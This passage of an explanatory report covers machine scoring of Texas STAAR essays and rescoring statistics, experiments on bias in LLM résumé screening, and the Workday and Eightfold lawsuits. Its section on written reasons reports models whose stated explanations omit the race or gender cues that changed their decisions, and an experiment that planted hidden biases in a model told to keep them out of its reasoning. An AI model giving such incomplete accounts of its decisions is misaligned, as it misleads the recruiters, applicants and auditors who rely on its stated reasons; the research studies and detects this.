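| Dallas, 2024 | Over 4,600 | About 2,000 | About 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | About 1,900 | 35% |
| All Texas, 2025 (reviews unfinished) | About 21,600 | Nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| All Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | Over 13,300 | 21% |

At $50 each, the unsuccessful Dallas requests of 2025 would have cost about $176,000. A large district can accept that cost because some of its other requests succeed, but a family with one test to rescore would probably lose its $50. Ben Jones, principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, thought it unlikely that parents at his school, where most students come from low-income families, would take that risk. The district submitted 59 of his students' tests, and 22 received higher scores. Seven students went from failing to passing, and some no longer had to take remedial English.

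Texas districts have their own reason to appeal, because the state grades schools on these scores. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, the 2025 ratings did not at first include Arlington's 4,370 rescoring requests, which the district had filed on time. The district reports that six schools gained a letter grade after it appealed over writing scores, and 38 others made smaller gains (CBS News Texas, *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*). A district may have less reason to appeal for a student whose score doesn't affect the school's rating.

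### Why the raised share is not an error rate

The Dallas result doesn't show that the software gets 35% of essays wrong, because Dallas chose which tests to send in. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) gives a much smaller figure for the state, where fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended answers on the 2026 reading tests had their scores changed. That isn't an error rate either, because it in effect counts every answer that nobody appealed as correct.

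Suppose software marks 10,000 essays and a human reader would give 800 of them a higher score. A district reads the essays and sends back those with the most doubtful scores first for rescoring.

| Essays sent back | Scores raised | Share of requests | Share of all essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 175 | 35% | 1.75% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 8% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but only the last row gives the true figure, because it is the only one in which a person rereads everything. The Texas figures have moved in the same way. Requests tripled between 2025 and 2026, and the share that led to a higher score fell from 28% to 21%, which could have happened without any improvement in the software.

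Texas sends a random sample of essays to human readers as a check, and this sample is better evidence than appeals. In spring 2024, the engine's score for ideas or conventions differed from the human score in 39% to 51% of the sampled essays, depending on the grade and the trait. Most differences were of one point, on scales that run to four or six. The average scores were close, so about half the differences presumably went each way. If so, human readers would have raised a fifth to a quarter of the scores on each trait in this sample, close to the share of requests that succeeded statewide in 2026.

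Much of the change from rescoring may therefore be ordinary disagreement between two scorers. Two human scorers gave an essay the same score on a trait 60% to 74% of the time, and each of the engine's two models matched a human scorer about as often. Humans had given 42% of the original scores that rose on rescoring in 2026, though they usually score little more than a quarter of the answers. They are given the borderline cases, so this doesn't mean they score worse than the engine.

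A Texas court reached a similar view in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued over the test. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore could show whether the software and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right. His argument is persuasive for a one-point difference, but less so for the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent back in 2025. Scores rose on 85% of them, in nearly 40% of cases by four points or more out of ten. In the random sample from 2024, the engine and human differed by at least two points on a third-grade trait in only about 7% of essays. Some of this gap could arise because staff picked out the worst mismatches, but scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests sent back across the state. Automatic zeros may partly explain the increases, since third-graders got them most often in 2024, but that is a guess.

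Since rescoring can only raise scores, it also favours whoever uses it most. A district that sends back thousands of essays gains from every chance difference in its favour and loses only the fee on the others. Its ratings are then compared with those of districts that sent back few.

### Rescoring without a request

Texas has started to rescore some essays without being asked. A state law, House Bill 8, requires this for certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency began early, with the high school English tests of December 2025, as it announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. A person now rescores the essay of any student who is one point short of the next level. These students don't have to notice an error or pay $50. But the rule would probably miss a student like the one in Lowell, because losing six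 points on an essay can leave a student well short of the next level.

Errors of that size still require someone to read the essay alongside its score. The Texas Education Agency (2025) has made this easier by letting districts download written answers in bulk from spring 2026. As introduced, Texas *H.B. No. 4390* (Davis) would require the agency to give parents written notice that a machine scored their child's answer and that they may ask for a rescore.

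The largest correction of 2026 came from the agency's annual review, not from appeals. The agency reread answers in which students type only a word, phrase or number, and gave about 27,200 students extra credit, according to The Texas Tribune. About half as many reading scores rose after rescoring requests. The scoring engine had not marked any of the reread answers. The agency gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" for "first", which a fixed answer key would reject but a person might accept.

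Having people score every essay would delay results and, the agency estimates, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. That is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading tests in 2026, compared with $50 for one failed rescoring request. Ofqual has a rule against using AI as the only marker. In the two states' English-language tests, only grade 10 in Massachusetts has a similar safeguard, with every essay also getting a human score.

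## Screening résumés: experiments on bias and on stated reasons

A second reader can rescore a school essay, but a rejected job applicant has no agreed score to compare with her own. Researchers therefore give a model two applications that differ only in something that should not matter, and check whether its decision changes. They have tested names, writing style and the order of the candidates this way. They have also checked whether the model's stated reasons include the thing that changed its decision.

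### Changing only the name

Experiments that vary the name on a résumé are older than language models. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with names typical of White Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in callback rates.

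In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) prompted fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. Each model judged every candidate separately, at temperature zero.

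GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 points more often. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured them. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

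The table shows five of the models. The last two columns give the number of pairs in which only one candidate got a yes.

| Model | Release | Candidates accepted | White minus Black, in points | Only the White-named accepted | Only the Black-named accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
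| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training developers use to make models behave well reversed the direction of the bias. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and one model is weak evidence about a whole generation of models. They also note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 percentage points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers. This comparison makes the human employers look less biased relative to the model than they were. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about nine in ten candidates, so the White-named ones got only about 2% more callbacks than the others, against 50% more in Boston and Chicago.

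The third column matters as much as the gaps. Given the same applications and the same prompt, one model accepted 13% of candidates and another accepted 91%. This is *predictive multiplicity*, in which equally defensible models or set-ups give different decisions about the same person. An employer could narrow the difference by telling the model how many people it wants to interview. Otherwise, an applicant's chances depend far more on which model the employer uses than on the applicant's name.

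### What an average gap leaves out

Statisticians call a pair with two different decisions a *discordant pair*. The gap depends only on these pairs:

gap = (pairs where only the White-named candidate gets a yes − pairs where only the Black-named candidate does) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap is close to zero because the two counts nearly cancel. But GPT-5.4-mini still split 1,775 pairs, 7.4% of the total, and in each of them one candidate got an interview while another with the same record did not. An audit that reported only the gap would miss these splits. GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case because it accepted so few people. More than four in ten of the White-named candidates it accepted had a Black-named counterpart with the same record whom it rejected, and so did more than four in ten of the Black-named candidates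 it accepted, with a White-named counterpart.

Some of the 1,775 pairs might have split even if both candidates had had the same name, because a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs of the same candidate. Whether the name or chance caused a rejection matters to an applicant who wants to prove discrimination.

In the experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 2,400 candidates with Black-sounding names. In about four in ten of those cases it accepted the counterpart with a White-sounding name, and in the rest it rejected both. A Black applicant rejected by the model can't tell from the average which group she belongs to. She could have a grievance even if the average favoured Black applicants. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-sounding names overall but still rejected 1,460 Black-named candidates whose White-named counterparts it accepted.

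Even if a rejected applicant could show that the model would accept the matched version of her résumé, she would have shown only that it applied the employer's standard inconsistently. The mistake might have been accepting the other résumé rather than rejecting hers. To win the interview, she would still need to argue that she meets the job's requirements.

The direct test would be to run her application several times under each of several different names and compare how often the model accepts it. Only the employer or its supplier could do this.

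### Removing the name

Some public employers delete names from résumés before anyone reads them. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how well this hides a candidate's ethnic or cultural background. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The versions of each résumé differed only in a short section on community work, activities and interests, and all listed English as the only language. They then asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, to choose the candidate's background from five options or answer that they could not tell.

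The models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and right 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faint. But they made little use of this information when scoring the same résumés against a job description. Chen and Xiao estimate that any general difference in scores between minority and Anglo candidates is below 0.13 points out of 100.

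Other set-ups have produced a larger effect. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Some open-weight models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college's name also indicates its prestige and location, so race may not explain the whole difference. Employers can't easily delete this information, because résumés normally include where someone studied.

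### Preferring machine-written prose

Many applicants now write their résumés with a language model, and employers may screen those résumés with the same model. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour text it wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured it on 2,245 real résumés written by people before such models came into wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. The same model then chose between the two summaries without seeing anything else. Both summaries described the same person, so the choice could not reflect a difference in qualifications.

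A model might still be right to prefer the machine's summary if it is better written. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They told the models to keep to the usual length of the human summaries. They used regression, a statistical adjustment, to allow for differences in features such as word length, tone, grammar and closeness to the rest of the résumé. They also paid 18 people to judge a sample of pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

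Their measure of bias is the difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(the model picks its own summary) − P(the model picks the human one)

After the adjustment, the five larger models preferred their own summaries by between 67 and 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap. It would pick its own summary 91% of the time and an equally good human one 9% of the time. The smallest model, with one billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training), showed no such preference.

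The human judgments are a better check than the regression, which can adjust only for measured features such as word count and so can miss differences in clarity. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries even when the human judges thought the human-written one was better. This part of the study was small, with three judges for each comparison and 30 pairs per judge.

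The term "self-preference" may also overstate the finding. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's. Llama showed little preference either way. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 12% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against Llama, but when Xu and colleagues used the human judgments to control for quality, they found no significant bias in any of the comparisons between models. Much of the effect appears to be a preference for machine-written prose in general. If so, an applicant would not need to guess which model the employer uses.

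To estimate how this bias affects applicants' chances, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates each appeared twice, once with the human summary and once with the machine's, and the model picked four of the ten résumés for interview. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. The résumés with machine-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Their advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

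If the 60% is a ratio, the machine-written résumés took about 2.5 of the four places. Elsewhere in the paper, "more likely" refers to a difference in percentage points, which would make the advantage larger. The simulation did not adjust for writing quality, so some of the advantage may have gone to clearer summaries, which are a better reason to choose a copywriter than a mechanic.

Two simple changes reduced the bias. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Letting two very small models vote alongside the large one reduced it to between 23% and 30%. However, the two small models can outvote the large one, and they may be poor judges of a candidate.

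An applicant who hears of this research can have a chatbot rewrite her résumé summary and apply again. She might then get an interview on the same qualifications, but the first rejection would stand.

### Order and layout

Models that compare candidates side by side can also show *position bias*, a preference for a candidate or text because of its place in the order shown. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose the better of two candidates for jobs in 70 professions, and collected about 30,700 usable decisions. The candidate listed first won 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one of the models favoured the first candidate, and the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second.

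In each pair, one résumé had a man's name and the other a woman's, and Rozado ran every pair again with the names swapped. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. The gap in selection rates between the résumés listed first and second was 27 percentage points, about twice the gap between women and men. When the models scored each résumé alone from 1 to 10, the difference between women and men became negligible.

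Rozado used machine-written résumés of very similar quality, so the models had little difference in merit to go on. The order in which candidates appear would presumably matter less if one were plainly stronger. But filling the last few places on a shortlist often means choosing between similar people.

The results also depend heavily on whether the model may declare a tie. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties in *Beyond the Name*, most models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. Minority candidates also appeared to win only 0.39 times as often as the Anglo candidates they were compared with. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination, so this result would look very serious in an audit. Once Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of cases.

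They conclude that the forced choice created the apparent discrimination. This is a sound warning to auditors, but an employer with four interview places also forces a choice. If two candidates tie for the fourth place, whatever breaks the tie decides who is rejected. An employer could show the model every pair of candidates in both orders, treat a changed answer as a tie, and have a person settle it or draw lots.

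Scoring each résumé separately avoids position bias, but the score can still depend on how the facts are presented. In a second experiment, Chen and Xiao (2026, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented the same facts about each in five versions of a résumé: an ordinary one with bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one in AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that software can produce when it extracts text from a file. The models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao then compared the scores of two candidates.

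The best of the six models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the better candidate the higher score 78% of the time. Changing the form of the résumés still altered the outcome of 29.6% of its comparisons. For the other models, the main results ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. In a separate breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B, the jumbled layout changed the most outcomes, at 47%.

These models are small and old, and the measure counts even a change from a tie to a narrow lead. A fifth of the comparisons were between candidates of equal standing, where a small shift in score is enough to change the result. A change could also correct a mistake. Still, the result suggests that a rejected applicant could first ask whether the text the model received was a readable copy of the file she sent. Unlike the model's preferences in writing style, this is a matter of fact that an employer could check in a minute.

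### Picking the better-qualified candidate

A screening model could ignore names, style and order and still fail to recognise the stronger applicant. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better qualified. The researchers started from 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications for a job. They made a stronger version by adding one, two or three of the employer's preferred qualifications, and a weaker version by removing the same number of required ones. The better candidate therefore had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

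The table shows how often four of the nine models chose the better candidate. Each range gives the results for résumés written by Claude and for those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Share of errors that were ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 93% |
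| Llama-3.1-8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 35% |

In most of the failures, the model wrongly declared a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the better candidate in about one in ten of the closest pairs, but it probably chose the worse one in fewer than one in a hundred. Llama-3.1-8B chose the worse one in about a fifth of them. A tie does less damage than a wrong choice if a recruiter then reads both résumés, although recruiters don't always correct a model's advice. Software that has to rank every candidate will place one of the tied candidates above the other.

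The test is also easier than real hiring. Real applicants seldom differ by only one qualification, and employers have to weigh one person's extra degree against another's extra experience. On a set of real résumés from Reddit, the models' success rate fell by nine points on average.

Castleman and colleagues then gave the models pairs of résumés with equal qualifications, where the right answer was a tie. When the résumés also indicated race or gender, most models picked a winner in more than 10% of pairs. When the résumés stated race and gender through an award or a membership, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of the pairs that included them, and other candidates in 24% on average. Gao and colleagues found a preference in the same direction in recent models. Claude and Gemini did not consistently do better on résumés they had written, which fits the weak evidence that models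 prefer their own writing to that of other models.

A company could instead build a model only for hiring. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 real applications, with personal details removed, to compare nine general language models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring records. Candidates counted as successful if they got an on-site interview, received an offer or were hired. Match Score would rate a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models.

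Match Score also had smaller differences between racial groups. Anzenberg and colleagues calculated the share of each group that scored at or above the median, then divided the lowest share by the highest. This ratio was 0.957 for Match Score and at most 0.809 for the language models.

All the named authors work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score and supplied the data. Job applicants have since sued the company. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them. The measure of success may also have favored Match Score. If recruiters could see the score when they decided whom to interview, a high score could have caused the success it appeared to predict.

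Unlike the paired tests, the racial figures compare real applicants from different groups, who may differ in experience or apply for different jobs. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't show that a model treated equal candidates unequally. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774, for example, compares Native American applicants with Asian ones. This may be why the language models look unfair to some minorities here, while in the paired experiments the recent ones mostly favoured Black candidates or neither group.

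### Whether the written reasons reveal the bias

A recruiter can't tell from a single explanation whether it reflects what caused the decision. Researchers can test this with paired résumés, because they know what they changed and can check whether the stated reasons mention it.

Karvonen and Marks first used short prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when answering only yes or no. Having the models reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all set-ups, the differences reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates.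 Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

This is a problem for any supplier that tests its product on a simple prompt and then lets employers add their own text. It also limits what can be concluded from Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4-mini, which found no gap but used a short prompt with the model's reasoning switched off.

Where decisions differed by race or gender, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for any mention of either, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points in one set-up. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, and none of its explanations for those decisions mentioned race or gender.

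One of these résumés belonged to an engineer with about 20 years in government and military IT. The model accepted it under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. In both explanations, the model praised the candidate's experience and leadership and listed the military background and the presentation of the résumé as concerns. It concluded that Williams's core skills were "transferable", but treated the same background as a reason to doubt that Baker belonged in the top group. A recruiter who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to question it.

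Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, and in those cases the model had no racial or gender influence to report. But chance changes should be equally likely in either direction, so they can't account for a consistent gap of 10 points. At least some of the explanations must have left out something that affected the result, though what they did include may have been true. The military background may well have brought the candidate close to the threshold, with the name determining the outcome.

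Karvonen and Marks also found evidence inside the open-weight models. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, u. While the model read a résumé, they moved its internal list v along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, b:

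new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. The researchers did the same for gender. The gaps in the models' decisions fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Removing the information on race and gender removed most of the bias, so that information had very probably been affecting the decisions, whatever the written reasons contained. An employer that rents a model over the internet normally can't make this change because it has no access to the model's internal numbers.

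*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for factors that influence a model, so that nobody has to guess them in advance. One language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that could matter. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and the model under test decides on both. The researchers report a factor as a hidden influence if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

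One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured Black candidates, typically by 3 to 5 points, without citing gender or race. One model favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description mentioned no language. In a loan example, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions, but the model judged the debts too high for the income in one and acceptable in the other.

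To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model and told it to keep half of them out of its reasoning. The method found 85% of these hidden biases and did not wrongly flag any that the model stated openly. But it can find only factors that the first model proposes. Because of the 30% threshold, a factor labeled "hidden" may still appear in some of the explanations. And a factor that a model uses without citing is not always improper, since good writing, for example, might be relevant to the job.

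Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and gender far more often than the other models. It referred to one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, against 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok still favoured Black-sounding names in hiring by about 3 points on some tests. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant. A model's mention of a factor therefore doesn't show whether that factor affected its decision.

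Extra training in step-by-step reasoning did not help either in the one comparison Arcuschin and colleagues made. On loans, QwQ-32B, which has such training, had as many hidden biases as a related model without it. All the models in both studies of written reasons date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better or worse.

An applicant can check what a model says about her against her own résumé, but she would have more trouble checking a comparison with another applicant. Castleman and colleagues found models that cited "better formatting" to justify choosing between equal candidates whose formatting was similar, and nobody could discover that without seeing both résumés. An influence the model left out would be harder still to find, because its explanation would read much like an honest one. To detect it, somebody has to rerun her application with the suspected factor changed, or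 compare the decisions on many applicants.

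## The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold

Comparing a system's decisions on many applicants requires records that employers and their software suppliers keep private. In the United States, a rejected applicant can sue and ask a judge to order these companies to hand some over. Two lawsuits are in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job seekers allege that Workday's screening tools reject older, Black, disabled and female applicants more often than others. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, two applicants allege that Eightfold sold employers scores on them without the safeguards that federal law attaches to credit reports, a claim that doesn't require proof of bias. Apart from ruling on disputes over evidence, the court has so far only decided which claims can go ahead.

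### The software

According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), Workday has over 11,500 customers, including more than 60% of the Fortune 500. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes three of its tools. Customers who buy Workday's recruiting software can use Candidate Skills Match, which measures how well an applicant's skills fit a job. In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore and began to offer two more tools, Spotlight for reviewing candidates and Fetch for finding people to suggest for open jobs. The article doesn't describe any of the three as a language model. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, so a language model probably did not cause the rejections he first complained about. The newer tools may work differently.

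Eightfold has published more about its Match Score, the product that its researchers compared with general language models. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues, 2026), filed by Kistler's lawyers, uses a post by an Eightfold engineer to describe how the score works. A language model first turns the résumé and the job description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that a machine learning engineer at a fintech company gets numbers close to those of a data scientist at an insurer. The software then calculates features such as shared skills, seniority and resemblance to people who have done the job well. It combines these features into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, using patterns learned from tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes.

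If that is right, a language model reads the application but a separate predictor sets the score. Nobody gives the predictor a written rubric, so the findings on prompt wording don't apply to it. The lawyers call the whole system a "proprietary Large Language Model", which seems too broad.

### Proving a pattern

US law forbids employers to reject people because of their race, sex, age or disability. It also forbids some practices that treat everybody alike but reject members of a protected group much more often, which lawyers call *disparate impact*. The employer's motive is irrelevant to disparate impact, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that even a tool adopted to increase diversity can create liability if its results go against a protected group. The employer can still win by justifying the practice, for instance by showing that it measures something the job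 requires. In age cases, it is enough to show that the practice is based on a reasonable factor other than age.

Suppose software passes 400 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 300 of 1,000 older ones. The ratio of the two pass rates is

(300 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (400 ÷ 1,000) = 0.75

This is below the regulators' threshold of 0.8. At the younger group's rate, 100 more of the older applicants would have passed. But the software rejected 700 older applicants, and the rates don't identify which 100 of them would have passed. A lawsuit over the pattern can win money for the rejected applicants and make the company change its software, but the pattern is much weaker evidence that any one of them should have had an interview.

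### Suing the supplier instead of the employer

The discrimination statutes regulate employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday was not one of Mobley's prospective employers. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), he then argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, filed a brief supporting him.

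In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the agent theory go ahead. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The argument depends on how much the software decides by itself. Epstein Becker Green contrasts tools that score or rank people with tools that only apply an employer's own fixed cut-offs, for which the supplier is less responsible.

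The theory matters most to an applicant rejected by many employers that use the same software. Without it, she would have to sue each employer separately over a tool that none of them built. A judgment against the supplier could change how the software scores applicants for all its customers.

Workday calls the claims false. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports the company's statement to Reuters that its tools don't make hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". The plaintiffs allege that the tools reject some applicants automatically, so whether they make decisions is a disputed question of fact. Ignoring protected traits doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact, because software that never sees an applicant's age can still favour recently fashionable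 skills and so reject far more older applicants than younger ones. Workday would then have to justify relying on those skills.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim only. Applicants in a similar position can opt in. The approval is not a finding of discrimination.

The next two rulings were on motions to dismiss. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, likens such a motion to a legal "So what?" because the defendant argues that the plaintiffs would have no claim even if everything they alleged were true. A judge who denies the motion has not decided whether any of the allegations are true.

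On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Workday had pointed out that Congress tried and failed to add applicants to the statute. It had also argued that the EEOC's contrary reading no longer carried weight, because the Supreme Court had ended the rule that made judges defer to agencies. Bussing fairly described what the order changed as "not much, carry on", but a win for Workday could have ended the nationwide action, because everyone in it is an applicant. Lin did dismiss some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, and the plaintiffs filed new versions on March 30.

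The ruling of June 22, 2026, is apparently the latest on the claims themselves. Many plaintiffs neither live in California nor applied for jobs there, so Workday argued that the state's discrimination law did not cover them. Lin disagreed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that an agent is directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday could therefore be liable even if the employer that used its software is not.

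She also let Jill Hughes's disability claim continue. Hughes alleges that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and reject people for it. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), Underwood notes that Workday argued only that Hughes had no permission to add these allegations, not that they were insufficient. The ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that a career gap can serve as a proxy for disability, although some reports present it as an endorsement. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on similar procedural grounds, along with a theory that Workday was liable because it uses the tools to hire its own staff.

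### The bias tests that the plaintiffs can't see

A claim of disparate impact depends on statistics. The plaintiffs asked for the tests Workday had run on its software for bias and for its customers' records on applicants. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests.

Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were meant to inform legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising the testing in a public fact sheet, but she decided that mentioning the tests was not enough to do so. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes the underlying performance data as still available to the plaintiffs. Another firm, Houston Harbaugh, reports that the privilege covers the data, the code and the results,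 and Maatman and colleagues also describe the data as privileged.

The customers' records were unavailable from Workday for a different reason. Workday's contract makes each employer the owner of its data, and Beeler found that Workday has no right to obtain that data on demand. The plaintiffs have therefore sent subpoenas to employers, some of which told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this among themselves.

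With the test results, the plaintiffs could see whether Workday's own figures showed a gap between groups and which version of the software produced it. Without the results, they have to compile figures from the records of many employers, who may have set up the software differently and recorded different facts about applicants. They also can't run the paired experiments that researchers use on public models unless they get access to the product. But Beeler reminded the parties that imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value".

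She also ordered Workday to hand over its EEO-1 reports and its records for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Because Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants, these documents may show what the company knew about differences between groups. But EEO-1 reports count employees by job category, race and sex. They don't include rejected applicants or anyone's age, so they are of little use for the nationwide claim.

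There is a reasonable case for the privilege, because a company that expects its test results to reach opposing lawyers may prefer not to test, and then nobody would find the bias. But Workday also tells the public that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, and a rejected applicant cannot check this claim. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction, so more results will probably be withheld as privileged.

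### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act would give an applicant

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. On December 17, 2025, she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a web address that included "eightfold.ai/careers". Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a job in responsible AI and got an automated rejection two days later. Neither woman got an interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold. They sued Eightfold on January 20, 2026, alleging that the company had scored them and that no employer had shown them the result.

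Their case rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that regulates *consumer reporting agencies*, companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A *consumer report* can cover a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics as well as debts, if the recipient will use it to decide on credit, insurance or a job. If a Match Score is a consumer report, an applicant should get the following.

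| Step | Duty under the Act | Use to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and consent | The employer tells her in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and gets her written permission | She learns that an outside company will assess her |
| Copy before refusal | Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer gives her a copy and a description of her rights | She can see the score and object before the decision |
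| Notice of refusal | The employer names the agency and tells her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors | She knows whom to contact |
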